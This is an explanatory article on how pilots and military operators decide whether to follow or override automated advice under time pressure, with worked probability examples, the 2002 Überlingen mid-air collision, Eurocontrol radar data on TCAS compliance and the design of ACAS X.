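# When pilots and military operators follow or override machine advice under time pressure

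## What machine advice is, and when it pays to refuse it

Aircraft, warships and air-defence posts have systems that recommend an action to a person who may have only seconds to decide. In an airliner, a collision-avoidance computer instructs the pilots to climb, or a ground-proximity system instructs them to pull up. In an air-defence post, a console labels a radar contact as hostile. Machine advice is output that names an action or a judgment and leaves the person free to refuse it. Research on how people respond belongs mainly to human factors, a field between psychology and engineering, which tries to explain why people sometimes refuse good advice and sometimes obey bad advice.

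A fighter pilot evading a surface-to-air missile may want to turn right when a display recommends a hard left turn. The pilot has years of training in missile evasion, and the software has a record from thousands of simulated shots. The advice may look strange to the pilot, but that alone does not show which of them is mistaken. The magazine Aerospace America reported that when American test crews let AI agents fly a jet against simulated missiles, one agent turned left by banking right and pushing, which produced negative g in the cockpit. A fighter pilot who took part said the agents at times did things that pilots would not recognise as a traditional evasion technique. Such a manoeuvre could be a useful new technique or a mistake, and a pilot seeing it for the first time as a missile approaches has little way to tell which.

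### From informing to acting

How much the disagreement matters depends on what the machine does next. A simple warning receiver shows the missile's direction, and the pilot picks the turn. A more elaborate system recommends the left turn and waits for the pilot to respond. A third design announces the left turn and begins it after, say, two seconds unless the pilot cancels. In the most automated design, the aircraft turns on its own. Defense One (2026) described a test of that last kind, flown late in 2025 in the experimental X-62A, in which the onboard AI responded to a simulated missile warning by carrying out the evasive manoeuvre without any action by the pilot.

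Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published a ten-level scale of automation in 1978, and engineers still use it. In 2000 Sheridan, Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens refined it by separating four stages of a task: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage can be automated to a different degree. An air-defence system may do all the sensing and classifying but leave the launch to an officer, who has full authority over that step but hardly any independent view of the earlier ones.

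The move from "waits for approval" to "acts unless cancelled" reverses what happens when the person is slow, though it looks small on such a scale. If a pilot freezes, a system that waits for approval doesn't turn the aircraft, while one that acts unless cancelled does, whether or not the turn is correct.

Hobbs and Li (2023), in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, use a coarser division and relate it to the time available for human decisions. A human *in* the loop approves every action, as in planning a trajectory. This assumes events are slow enough that the person knows the state of the system and can evaluate the recommendation. A human *on* the loop supervises a machine that acts independently, because human decisions may come too late. A human *out of* the loop gives at most some initial guidance, for instance when regular communication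 is impossible.

A hypothetical case with plausible numbers shows how the pilot's chance to check the advice depends on time. In this case, the turn is useful only if the aircraft starts it within eight seconds of the warning. The pilot needs two seconds to notice and read the display, and moving the stick and waiting for the aircraft to respond takes two more. That leaves four seconds to glance outside, look at a second sensor or consult the other crew member. If the missile is launched from closer in and the turn must start within four seconds, there is no time to check. The pilot can still obey or refuse, but he has to rely on the opinion of the machine he formed before take-off. An approval button would still have legal meaning in that cockpit, but it would lose most of its value as a check.

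### Compliance, reliance and the errors that go with them

Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* distinguished two responses to a warning system that people commonly call "trust". Compliance is doing what the machine recommends. Reliance is leaving a matter to the machine, which includes taking its silence to mean that nothing is wrong. A pilot who has heard dozens of false alarms may stop complying with warnings but still assume that all is well when the system is silent. In principle, compliance should depend on the share of warnings that are true, which can be low where real threats are rare, and reliance should depend on how often nothing is wrong when the system is silent.

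Override is acting against the advice, or cancelling an action that the machine has begun.

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of error. A person makes an error of omission by failing to act because the automation gave no alert, and an error of commission by following its incorrect directions. The paper treats both as the usual forms of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on an automated system, in severe cases even against contradictory evidence. For judging individual cases, it is more helpful to limit the term to following a machine's output when the other available evidence shows it to be wrong. Under this narrower definition, a pilot who obeys a faulty left-turn command with no sign that it is faulty has made an error of commission without showing automation bias.

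Once the machine has given advice, there are four possibilities.

| | Person follows | Person refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice right** | The machine's skill pays off | A needless loss, possibly algorithm aversion |
| **Advice wrong** | Commission error, possibly automation bias | The person prevents the machine's error |

The table excludes omission errors because they involve no advice to follow or refuse. The outcome in the bottom-right cell is also a little too optimistic when there are more than two options, because a pilot can correctly refuse a left turn and then make an equally fatal dive.

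A compliance rate counts all the advice operators followed, whether it was right or wrong, so it cannot by itself measure good judgment. If a machine is right in 85 of 100 cases and its operators follow it in 90, they must have followed wrong advice at least five times. If they follow it in 85, they may have followed all the good advice and refused all the bad, or they may have refused 15 good recommendations and followed all 15 bad ones.

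### The arithmetic of a disagreement

Suppose that in the missile example only two turns are possible. Over many such situations, the machine is right 85% of the time and the pilot, judging alone, is right 70% of the time. Their errors are independent. When the two disagree, how likely is each to be right?

Disagreement comes about in two ways. The machine is right and the pilot wrong in 0.85 × 0.30 = 0.255 of all cases. The machine is wrong and the pilot right in 0.15 × 0.70 = 0.105. So they disagree in 36% of cases, and the machine is right in 0.255 / (0.255 + 0.105), or about 71%, of those. The odds in its favour are 2.43 to 1. In general they equal the machine's own odds of being right divided by the pilot's:

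[*m* / (1 − *m*)] / [*p* / (1 − *p*)]

where *m* and *p* are the two accuracies. Here that is 5.67 divided by 2.33.

A pilot who knows nothing beyond these figures should therefore always turn left, against his own judgment. He should refuse the advice only if he has further evidence that is more than about 2.4 times as likely to appear when right is correct as when left is. Evidence that is twice as likely raises the chance that right is correct from 29% to about 45%, which is not enough. Evidence that is five times as likely raises it to about 67%, and he should then refuse.

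The evidence must also be new. If the pilot prefers the right turn because of the missile's bearing, his 70% already reflects that bearing, and the machine's 85% very likely does too. If he cites it again when the display contradicts him, he counts it twice. This is easy to do under stress, because the reasons for a first judgment are the ones that come to mind when someone or something disagrees.

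Average accuracy can differ from accuracy in a particular case. If a pilot has learned that he is right 90% of the time when he feels sure and far less often when he does not, then when he feels sure and the machine disagrees, the odds are about 1.6 to 1 in his favour. The machine's accuracy may also fall, from 85% on a test range to 60% against a missile that the tests did not include. A pilot who is right 70% of the time would then be right in about 61% of disagreements. Calibrated trust means trust that changes with the machine's reliability in the situation at hand, so a single accuracy figure in a manual is not enough to set it.

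Signal detection theory, the standard mathematical treatment of judgments made from noisy evidence, gives an estimate of how much a pilot could gain by weighing his own judgment and the machine's perfectly. It describes an observer by a sensitivity *d′*, the distance between the two situations as the observer perceives them, in units of the noise. An unbiased observer who meets both situations equally often is right with probability Φ(*d′*/2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The machine's accuracy of 85% corresponds to a *d′* of about 2.07, and the pilot's 70% to about 1.05. If both can express degrees of certainty, the ideal combination has a sensitivity of √(2.07² + 1.05²), about 2.32, and an accuracy of about 88%. That is roughly three percentage points better than always following the machine, while a pilot who always trusts himself does fifteen points worse. These figures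 leave out any private knowledge the pilot may have, and most of the case for refusing the advice has to rest on that knowledge.

### Shared errors and unequal costs

Independent errors are a convenient assumption and often a false one. Pilot and machine may read the same faulty radar. The machine may have learned from the choices of pilots who went through the same school. With the accuracies fixed at 85% and 70%, the only thing left to vary is how often both are wrong at once:

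| Both wrong | They disagree | Machine right when they disagree | Right when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (errors never coincide) | 45% | 67% | 100% |
| 4.5% (independent) | 36% | 71% | 93% |
| 10% | 25% | 80% | 87% |
| 15% (the pilot shares every machine error) | 15% | 100% | 82% |

Shared errors strengthen the case for following the machine when it and the pilot disagree. The pilot can beat the machine only in cases where it errs and he does not, and shared errors leave fewer of those cases. When shared errors reach 10% of cases, the evidence he needs to refuse rises from 2.4:1 to 4:1. Shared errors also make agreement less reassuring, so if the pilot and the machine both favor a left turn, their agreement is worth much less when both depend on one radar.

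The harm each mistake would do can move the threshold just as far. Write *F* for the harm of following wrong advice and *R* for the harm of refusing right advice. When the odds are 2.43 to 1 that the machine is right in a disagreement, refusing is the better choice if *F* is more than 2.43 times *R*. In the missile case, both mistakes lose the aircraft, so *F* equals *R* and only the probabilities matter. But if flying into a hillside is a thousand times as bad as a needless climb, a pilot who gets a ground-collision warning should pull up even when the chance that it is true is as low as one in a thousand. This calculation leaves out how needless climbs wear down the pilot's patience, and a pilot who has stopped believing the warning gains nothing from it. When a console labels a contact hostile, both errors can be terrible, because wrongly following the label can destroy an airliner and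 wrongly refusing it can lose the ship. The console's accuracy doesn't determine how to weigh those harms against each other, and somebody has to do that before the contact appears.

### Broken legs and algorithm aversion

The standard justification for refusing machine advice comes from the psychologist Paul Meehl, who compared predictions by experts with predictions by formula in a 1954 book. He imagined a formula that gives a professor a 90% probability of going to the cinema tonight. A sensible person who learned that the professor had just broken his leg would reject the prediction, because the formula doesn't account for broken legs and the injury would keep him at home almost regardless of his habits.

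A broken leg is evidence that neither judgment has yet used and that is far stronger than 2.4 to 1. Pilots sometimes have such evidence. A wingman the display has no data on may be flying close on the left, a damaged control surface may make a hard left turn impossible, or the pilot may have just heard over the radio that the "missile" is a flare from a friendly aircraft. In each case, the pilot can say what is missing from the machine's inputs and why that changes the answer.

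Statistically favoured advice (advice to take the option that succeeds most often in situations the machine treats as alike) is open to the objection that the situations are not alike, but the pilot has to name a relevant difference. Some people go further and hold that statistics never bind the individual case. Gordon Allport, a psychologist whom Meehl quoted, objected that an 80% rate of reoffending among delinquents from broken homes does not give *this* delinquent an 80% chance. Every missile shot is likewise unique, but that doesn't help the pilot decide. Unless he can name the feature that sets this shot apart, his own hunch about it also rests on past shots that he takes to be similar, and his record with those is 70%.

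People see too many "broken legs", the special circumstances that justify setting a formula aside. Meehl thought one should do so very seldom. In the worked example, refusals made without special evidence are right 29% of the time, and a pilot who refuses because of special circumstances gains only if more than half of those refusals are right. Few pilots will face enough missiles to learn whether their own refusals meet that standard.

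People who refuse machine advice are usually accused of algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a machine's advice although they know, or could know, that it is better than their own judgment. The most direct evidence for something like this comes from laboratory tasks in which people look for a signal in noise with the help of an automated aid. Bartlett and McCarley, in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, gave people an aid that was 93% reliable and compared their results with seven statistical models of how two judges might combine their opinions. McCarley (2020), in *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, used an aid with a *d′* of 3 (about 93% correct, by the formula above) that also estimated its own certainty. The human-machine teams performed close to the least efficient models and were clearly less efficient than pairs of human collaborators.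 In *Leaving money on the table*, an experiment with 127 participants, people fell furthest short of the optimum when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest, the conditions in which they had most to gain from the aid.

These results are hard to explain by broken legs, because a signal detection task leaves little room for private facts. They also do not show what a pilot would do with a missile behind him. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) discusses research on automation bias, which suggests that people are often overconfident in AI, and research on algorithm aversion, which shows that people grow more cautious about algorithms as the stakes rise. If pilots also grow more cautious as the stakes rise, underuse of machine advice might be worse in the cockpit than in the laboratory. Time pressure may well have the opposite effect, and only experiments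 that vary it can separate the two effects.

The same person can show both tendencies. According to Hobbs and Li, people generally begin by assuming that automation is perfect, so they overtrust it, and any mistake then quickly erodes that trust. Some of that erosion is reasonable. If a pilot starts with odds of nine to one that a new system is right 85% of the time rather than half the time, one observed error should lower those odds to 2.7 to one, a large drop that still favours the system. Switching it off after that one error would be an overreaction, unless the error revealed a defect that will recur. A system that is right 85% of the time makes a mistake about once in seven recommendations, so he should expect an error early on.

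### How researchers study such conflicts

We can't say that someone was biased toward a machine's advice or averse to it without knowing what the person knew, what the machine's track record was and what else the person could have checked. No single method provides all of this information.

Accident investigators get the closest view of real decisions. From voice recordings, radar tracks and system logs, they can often establish the order of events to the second, including which data were on the screen. But they mostly study failures. A crew that obeyed a correct warning or overrode a false one, and then landed safely, seldom gets a full investigation, so accident reports cannot show how often refusing is a mistake. Recorded data from routine flights include these uneventful cases, which lets analysts count how many crews responded to a warning and measure how fast and how hard they did so.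 The data rarely show why a crew acted as it did. For example, a crew that ignored a climb command may have had the other aircraft in sight, or may have been looking at something else.

In a simulator, experimenters can plant an error, so they know for certain when the advice is wrong. A comparison group without advice is just as important, because people also make mistakes unaided. *Beyond Recommendations* (2024), a study in which pilots chose an airport to divert to, had both a planted error and a comparison group. One of the eight pilots without AI support chose the flawed option without considering the traffic there. Six of the eight who saw a version of the system that recommended that option did the same. The groups were very small, and the 95% confidence interval for the estimated sixfold increase runs from 0.92 to about 39, which includes no effect, although the study's one-sided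 test gave *p* = 0.02. Even with larger groups, simulator studies would still be limited because participants expect something to go wrong and no lives are at risk.

Surveys are inexpensive and reach many pilots, but they mostly measure attitudes. In a review of the field, *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021) distinguish the perception that a system is trustworthy, trust as an attitude, and the trusting behaviour that may follow. Researchers usually measure perceptions and attitudes with questionnaires, but they have to observe people to measure behaviour. Physiological recordings don't rely on people to observe their own minds, which they do poorly, but have other weaknesses. Kohn, de Visser and colleagues criticise researchers for relying on a few popular questionnaires, some of which may be flawed, or inventing new ones without validating them. They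 add that occasional ratings are a poor measure of trust because it changes during use. Pilots' behaviour can also differ from their attitudes. A pilot may obey a warning he distrusts because the rules demand it, or switch off a system on a busy approach despite praising it in a questionnaire.

Interviews in squadrons and on ships reveal what logs don't record, such as which alerts crews have come to regard as a nuisance and why. But they depend on memory and on what serving officers are willing to tell a stranger. They are also distorted, as are accident reports and pilots' own conclusions about their machines, because people judge a decision by how it turned out. In the example with 85% and 70%, of every hundred pilots who refuse the left turn without fresh evidence, about twenty-nine will have turned the correct way. Those pilots can truthfully say that the machine was wrong and they were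 right, but they still made a poor decision given what they knew at the time. The missile may also have missed for reasons unrelated to the turn, and outside a simulator nobody can repeat the shot to see what would have happened with the other turn.

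## Mid-air collision warnings: the Überlingen accident and the record of pilot compliance

Airliners carry a computer that instructs the pilots to climb or descend when air traffic control has failed to keep them clear of another aircraft. American authorities made this Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) compulsory on larger airliners at the end of 1993, and European authorities did so from 2000. Its instructions count as advice because pilots can refuse them. At cruising altitude, the instructions come about half a minute before the aircraft would meet. In 2002, one crew refused the advice over the German town of Überlingen, and 71 people died in the collision. Radar recordings of ordinary flights now give some idea of how often crews refuse the advice or follow it badly.

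### From transponder reply to instruction

TCAS works independently of ground equipment. It interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft by radio, and they reply with their altitude. The delay before each reply gives the distance, and a directional antenna gives a rough bearing. The computer uses successive replies to calculate how fast the distance is shrinking and whether the other aircraft is climbing or descending. TCAS cannot detect an aircraft without a working transponder.

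The computer divides the distance by the closing speed to estimate the time left until the closest approach, then projects both altitudes forward to that moment. If the aircraft would pass too close vertically, the pilots get two warnings, which above 20,000 feet come 48 and 35 seconds before the closest approach, according to BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the German accident investigators' account of the Überlingen collision. The first is a traffic advisory. A voice calls "traffic, traffic" and the other aircraft turns yellow on the display. The pilots should look for it but not manoeuvre. The second is a resolution advisory, which gives an instruction such as "climb, climb" or "descend, descend" but never advises a turn. A green arc on the vertical speed indicator shows the rate to fly, normally 1,500 feet per minute, and a red arc shows the rates to avoid. The computer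 repeats the calculation every second and can strengthen the advisory to 2,500 feet per minute, weaken it or reverse it.

The computer chooses between a climb and a descent by simulating both. The simulation assumes that the pilot starts the manoeuvre within five seconds and changes the vertical speed with an acceleration of about a quarter of *g*. The computer then generally picks the direction that leaves more vertical distance between the aircraft. When both aircraft have TCAS, their computers also exchange messages. Once one has selected a climb, its message restricts the other to a descent. If both select the same direction at the same instant, one of them switches according to a fixed rule based on their transponder addresses.

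Two aircraft at the same altitude, 6 nautical miles apart and closing at 900 knots, will meet in 24 seconds. A pilot told to climb who reacts after 5 seconds and climbs at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second, gains about 475 feet in the remaining time. One who reacts after 12 seconds gains about 300. These figures ignore the roughly three seconds needed to reach that climb rate at a quarter of *g*, which would reduce each gain by about 40 feet. A pilot who descends instead, after the same 5 seconds, ends up about 475 feet below the original altitude, and the other aircraft may be descending too.

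### Überlingen, 1 July 2002

A Tupolev Tu-154M with 69 people on board was flying from Moscow to Barcelona. A Boeing 757 freighter with two pilots was flying from Bergamo to Brussels. They approached each other at right angles, both at 36,000 feet, on a dark night with visibility of at least 10 kilometres.

One controller in Zurich was responsible for both aircraft while also guiding a delayed Airbus from the next workstation, on another frequency. His colleague was resting, an arrangement that the management of the Swiss air navigation company had tolerated for years. Technicians had put the radar system into a fallback mode that removed the visual conflict alert from his screen, and had taken the main telephone lines out of service. He tried seven times to reach Friedrichshafen airport on a backup line that had broken down. By the last minute the main lines were working again, but nobody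 had told him. Controllers in Karlsruhe called three times and got no answer.

The BFU investigators reconstructed the two cockpits from the flight recorders, the voice recordings and the data in the Tupolev's TCAS computer.

| Seconds before collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Traffic advisory | Traffic advisory |
| 43 | Controller starts to order a fast descent to 35,000 feet because of crossing traffic | |
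| 36 | Pilot pushes the nose down; TCAS issues "climb, climb" | TCAS issues "descend, descend" |
| 34 | | Pilot switches off the autopilot and starts to descend |
| 33 | Copilot reads out the climb advisory; instructor replies that the controller is guiding them down | |
| 29 | Controller repeats the order; instructor acknowledges it | |
| 22 | | TCAS issues "increase descent" |
| 13 | | Crew reports a "TCAS descent" to the controller |
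| 8 | TCAS issues "increase climb" | |
| 0 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

The controller did not know about either advisory when he gave his orders. TCAS had no active link to the ground, the Tupolev crew never mentioned the instruction to climb, and the Boeing's report came too late to help. The Boeing crew could hear the controller's exchanges with the Tupolev because both aircraft were on the same frequency.

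The aircraft collided because both descended, the Tupolev on the controller's order and the Boeing on TCAS advice. The controller's order would probably have worked if the Boeing had stayed level. The Tupolev lost 1,110 feet between the start of its descent and the collision, so it would have passed about that far below. Specialists from Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, simulated the encounter and found that the first TCAS advisories would also have separated the aircraft safely if both crews had followed them accurately.

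### Why the Tupolev crew followed the controller

The documents that governed the flight did not make clear whether TCAS or the controller took priority. One chapter of the Tupolev's operations manual described lookout and the correct execution of controllers' instructions as the most important protection against collisions, and TCAS as an additional instrument. Another passage prohibited any manoeuvre contrary to a TCAS advisory. The manufacturer's guide, available in English and Russian, introduced TCAS as a backup to air traffic control but required pilots to follow an advisory that conflicted with a controller's clearance, unless they invoked their emergency authority.

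The international rules were no clearer. An annex published by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air transport, warned that pilots must avoid manoeuvres opposite to an advisory, but ICAO's operating procedures left them free to use their "best judgement and full authority" in resolving a conflict. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reported the investigators' finding that national regulators and manufacturers had interpreted these texts differently. A 1998 European training leaflet explicitly gave TCAS precedence, but it was only guidance for operators.

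Nobody survived to explain the crew's choice, but the recordings make it fairly easy to understand. The controller spoke first, and the pilot pushed the nose down in the same second as TCAS issued a climb advisory. Following the advisory would have meant reversing a manoeuvre he had just begun. The controller had also given a reason, crossing traffic, which matched what the crew had been watching on their display for more than a minute and a half.

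Rank may have mattered as well. Five men were in the cockpit, and the captain was flying from the left seat under the supervision of an instructor, who was in command. The copilot, who sat behind them and had no official function on this flight, pointed out that the TCAS instruction was to climb. The instructor answered, and the copilot asked, "descend?" Three seconds later the captain pulled on the control column and the descent stopped steepening. At almost the same moment the controller repeated his order to descend, and the captain pushed the nose down again. If the captain had begun to doubt the descent, the repeated order may have kept him from acting on that doubt.

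The controller added that the other aircraft was at two o'clock, ahead and to the right. It was actually on the left, as the copilot immediately said. The crew might have wondered whether there was a third aircraft that TCAS had not shown, although the voice recording does not establish that they did.

The two crews had also been trained differently. Both Boeing pilots had practised responding to advisories in a simulator, and their airline's manual prohibited manoeuvres contrary to an advisory. The Russian programme consisted of 40 hours of theory and 8 hours of practical training aboard an aircraft.

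The Tupolev crew had two advisers and believed the one who normally has the wider view, so it would be a stretch to call their decision algorithm aversion. A controller sees all the traffic in his sector and plans many minutes ahead. In the last half minute, however, TCAS had the better information, because it measured the distance every second, while the radar picture in Zurich updated only every twelve. The formula for disagreement between a person and a machine would apply just as well to two advisers, but the crew would have needed to know how accurate each was in that half minute. They could not have learned this from the controller's general record, and they had no way of knowing how little of his usual equipment he had that night.

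### The Japanese near miss and the change of rule

Seventeen months earlier, a very similar conflict over Japan had ended without a collision. On 31 January 2001, a Japan Airlines Boeing 747 and a DC-10 of the same airline were on conflicting paths near Yaizu, south-west of Tokyo. A trainee controller meant to tell the DC-10 to descend but used the 747's flight number. The 747's captain started to descend. TCAS then advised him to climb and the DC-10's crew to descend. He kept descending and the DC-10's crew followed their advisory, so both aircraft were descending. At the last moment, the 747's captain saw the other aircraft and dived beneath it. They missed by roughly 135 metres, and about 100 people on the 747 were injured.

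In both cases the controller's order came before the TCAS advisory, and one crew kept following the order while the other obeyed TCAS. The Japanese trainee gave the order to the wrong aircraft, and the Zurich controller gave his too late. The Japanese encounter took place in daylight, so the 747's captain could judge by eye where to go. The Tupolev crew also saw the Boeing before the collision, but only as lights against a night sky.

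In a report published in July 2002, days after Überlingen, Japanese investigators asked ICAO to make clear that TCAS takes precedence. German investigators asked for the same. ICAO changed its procedures in November 2003. Pilots must now follow a resolution advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft, and they must never manoeuvre in the direction opposite to the advisory. OPSGROUP, an information service for flight crews and operators, gives terrain and a stall as examples of the more serious dangers that justify an exception.

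The new rule takes away from pilots a decision they are badly placed to make, since a crew with thirty seconds cannot find out whether TCAS or the controller has the better data. The rule makes sense as long as TCAS is the better guide once it has issued an advisory, whether or not it is right more often than controllers in general. TCAS coordinates its advisory with the unit in the other aircraft, which a controller working alone cannot do.

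### One pilot's refusal and the other pilot's advice

Most machine advice is good or bad whatever anyone else does with it. An instruction to climb can be correct *because* another crew is descending. The geometry at Überlingen shows how much depends on this. Take two aircraft at the same altitude, with 36 seconds to go and crews who react after 5 seconds and then move at 1,500 feet per minute. Each covers about 775 feet, again ignoring the time needed to build up the rate. The vertical distance when their paths cross is then:

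| | Boeing descends as advised | Boeing stays level |
|---|---|---|
| **Tupolev climbs as advised** | 1,550 feet | 775 feet |
| **Tupolev stays level** | 775 feet | 0 feet |
| **Tupolev descends** | 0 feet | 775 feet |

A crew that ignores its advisory halves the margin the advisories are meant to create, while flying the opposite way removes it entirely and makes the other crew's correct response part of the danger. The American guidance of the time, which BFU quotes, held that a crew who do not respond take responsibility for achieving safe operation, but the other crew shares the risk equally and has no say in the decision.

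TCAS can partly repair such a situation by changing its advice. At Überlingen, the Boeing crew followed its instruction to descend faster while the Tupolev was also descending. A reversal, in which the Boeing climbed and the Tupolev descended, could have separated them. The software version on both aircraft allowed reversals, but this encounter did not meet its conditions for issuing one. Engineers had developed a modification before the accident. When Eurocontrol's specialists ran the encounter with the modified software, it produced a reversal that would have separated the aircraft in time if the Boeing crew had followed it. The modification later became part of TCAS version 7.1.

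Even with that repair, a computer needs a few seconds to establish that the other crew is going the wrong way, and the crew that has been obeying then needs a few more to reverse its own manoeuvre.

### What radar recordings show

The largest recent European study is Eurocontrol's *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022). It used twelve months of radar data from the busiest part of European airspace, covering more than nine million flight hours. Aircraft transponders had reported each advisory to the ground. Excluding advisories shorter than eight seconds left 1,176 first advisories. The data lacked the required vertical speed for 144 of these, leaving 1,032 to assess for compliance.

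Eight seconds after the advisory, 38% of crews had followed it, 24% had responded too weakly, 5% had responded too strongly, and 34% were flying in the opposite direction to the one advised. The figures attracted much attention. OPSGROUP, for example, reported that a third of aircraft had manoeuvred in the wrong direction.

That is probably too harsh, because of how the method classified responses. About two thirds of the advisories were instructions to level off, typically for an aircraft climbing or descending quickly towards its assigned altitude. Suppose a crew climbing at 2,100 feet per minute responds exactly as TCAS's designers expect, taking five seconds to react and then reducing the climb by about 480 feet per minute every second. After eight seconds they are still climbing at about 650 feet per minute. The method would count them as flying the wrong way, although they will be level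 a second or two later.

Michalski and Drozdowski therefore added a second method, which allows for the reaction time, the limit on acceleration and the aircraft's initial vertical speed. It also tolerates an error of 300 feet per minute in the radar data.

| Response after 8 seconds | Original method | Revised method |
|---|---|---|
| Followed | 38% | 55% |
| Right direction, too weak | 24% | 31% |
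| No response | (not a separate category) | 9% |
| Opposite direction | 34% | 1% |
| Excessive | 5% | 4% |

Opposite manoeuvres almost disappear under the revised method. Most crews go the right way, but often too slowly or too gently, and a minority make no detectable response. Twelve seconds after the advisory, about 54 or 55% of responses are correct by either method.

Compliance was below average for the advisories that matter most. Under the revised method, crews followed only 30% of climb advisories and 34% of descend advisories. Compliance was lowest among aircraft in level flight, as both were at Überlingen. Of the 38 level aircraft told to climb or descend, 2 complied fully, 11 responded weakly, 24 showed no response and 1 went the opposite way. The sample is small and the radar trackers updated only every four seconds, so these figures can't establish a national or global rate.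 Still, measurement error alone seems unlikely to have made a sharp climb look like level flight 24 times.

Airline crews followed 59% of advisories, and business-jet crews followed 40%. Most differences between aircraft types were too small to interpret or came from groups that were too small.

Weak responses matter because TCAS does not leave a large margin. In close encounters, where the aircraft passed within one nautical mile horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically, 17 crews did not respond to a climb advisory. Their average vertical distance from the other aircraft was 297 feet, and the smallest was 24 feet. The two crews who followed a climb advisory averaged 625 feet. Two cases prove little, but the difference was in the same direction for descend advisories, where the five crews who complied averaged 393 feet and the nine who did not respond averaged 250 feet.

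*Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories* (Pritchett and Fleming, 2013) shows how much a compliance rate depends on its definition. In the experiment, pilots complied for 96.6% of an advisory's duration on average, but they complied fully in only 68% of the runs. For collision avoidance, the timing of the lapses matters more than either figure, because a pilot who responds a few seconds late may never make up the lost height.

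### Why pilots do not follow

Michalski and Drozdowski measured pilots' responses but did not investigate the reasons for them, so explanations have to come from procedures, other studies and what the encounters have in common.

Pilots may have the other aircraft in sight, which gives them evidence that the machine lacks and can justify overruling it. The American guidance that BFU quotes allowed a crew to disregard an advisory if they could assure separation by definitely identifying the aircraft that caused it. But pilots can pick out the wrong aircraft, and the relative altitude of distant lights is difficult to judge. Twenty seconds before the climb advisory, the Tupolev's captain said that the other aircraft was in sight. After the advisory, the instructor asked where it was, and the navigator expected it to pass beneath them. Visual contact also fails to explain the pattern in the radar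 data. It should be more common at low altitude, where aircraft close more slowly, yet after eight seconds only 4 of 28 crews above 29,000 feet had achieved the climb that their advisory required.

Many advisories seem needless to the crews who receive them. A crew climbing fast towards 34,000 feet may plan to level off there, 1,000 feet below traffic at 35,000. TCAS has no information about that plan, so it assumes the climb will continue. The resulting advisory is correct under the system's rules but a nuisance to the crew, and Michalski and Drozdowski mention a common view among specialists that pilots often delay their response until they reach the assigned altitude. The crew is usually right that nothing will happen, except in the rare case when someone has misheard the clearance or set the wrong altitude. The advisory looks the same in both cases.

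The problem also occurs in the United States. Olszta and Olson, of MIT Lincoln Laboratory, analysed 36,689 advisories from five American terminal areas, the busy airspace around large airports, to find out whether nuisance advisories exist and how they affect traffic and workload. Some aviation organisations wanted fewer advisories where the alerting criteria conflict with normal, safe separation. For instance, a controller near an American airport may legitimately let a light aircraft pass 500 feet below an airliner, which is close enough to set off TCAS.

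Pilots approaching parallel runways sometimes switch TCAS to a mode that gives only traffic advisories, because a nearby aircraft they can already see might otherwise trigger unwanted instructions close to the ground. In this mode they receive no instructions to follow or override. The nearby aircraft's TCAS can still issue instructions to its own crew, but it treats the first aircraft as unequipped and cannot coordinate with it. Some crews appear to leave TCAS in the restricted mode by mistake. In two weeks of airline traffic, Michalski and Drozdowski found that 696 of 122,068 flights stayed in it for at least five minutes above 10,000 feet, though equipment faults may account for some of them.

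A controller's instruction can still conflict with a TCAS advisory, as happened at Überlingen, because the controller may speak seconds before TCAS issues its advisory. The rule is now clear that a pilot who has already begun to follow the controller's instruction must switch to following the advisory at once.

Pilots also get little practice with real advisories. The European data contain about one first advisory per 7,000 flight hours, so a pilot who flies 800 hours a year would get one roughly every nine years, and it would probably be needless. Pilots therefore learn to follow advisories almost entirely through training, and what they learn from experience is mostly that the danger would have passed anyway. Pritchett and Fleming found that a training programme was effective, while changes to the traffic display made no significant difference.

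### ACAS X: advice from probabilities and costs

TCAS projects the aircraft forward along an expected path and applies a long list of rules to the result. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory designed a successor, ACAS X, for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Its engineers instead specify how aircraft are likely to move and how bad each outcome would be, and a computer derives the advice from that.

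The model describes an encounter by the difference in altitude, the two vertical speeds, the time until the aircraft lose horizontal separation and the advisory already in force. It assigns probabilities to what could happen over the next second, since the other aircraft may level off or steepen its climb, and the pilot may respond promptly or late. The cost of a near collision is very high. An alert has a small cost, and strengthening or reversing an advisory has a further cost. For a state *s*, the lowest achievable expected cost is

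*J*(*s*) = min over *a* of [ *C*(*s*, *a*) + Σ *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) *J*(*s′*) ]

Here *a* is an option, such as staying silent or advising a climb, and *C* is its immediate cost. The sum runs over the states *s′* that may follow, weighting the future cost of each by its probability *P*. Engineers solve this equation before any flight, starting when the aircraft meet and working backwards second by second, and store the results in a large table. In the air, the system estimates how likely each state is from noisy measurements, looks up the costs and selects the option with the lowest cost. If the other aircraft has already chosen a direction, the system rules out incompatible advice.

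Invented numbers make the trade-off visible. Let a near collision cost 1 and an alert 0.001. The expected costs at two moments in an encounter might be:

| Time to closest approach | Stay silent for another second | Advise a climb | Advise a descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 seconds | 0.0006 | 0.0002 + 0.001 = 0.0012 | 0.0004 + 0.001 = 0.0014 |
| 25 seconds | 0.006 | 0.002 + 0.001 = 0.003 | 0.009 + 0.001 = 0.010 |

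With 40 seconds left, a climb would reduce the risk of a near collision by two thirds, but staying silent is still better because the other aircraft will probably level off and there is time to alert later. With 25 seconds left, the climb is the best option. Under the penalties the designers assigned to alerts and near collisions, an alert is worthwhile only if it lowers the probability of a near collision by more than one in a thousand. In setting those penalties, they decided in advance how many needless alerts they would accept to prevent one near collision.

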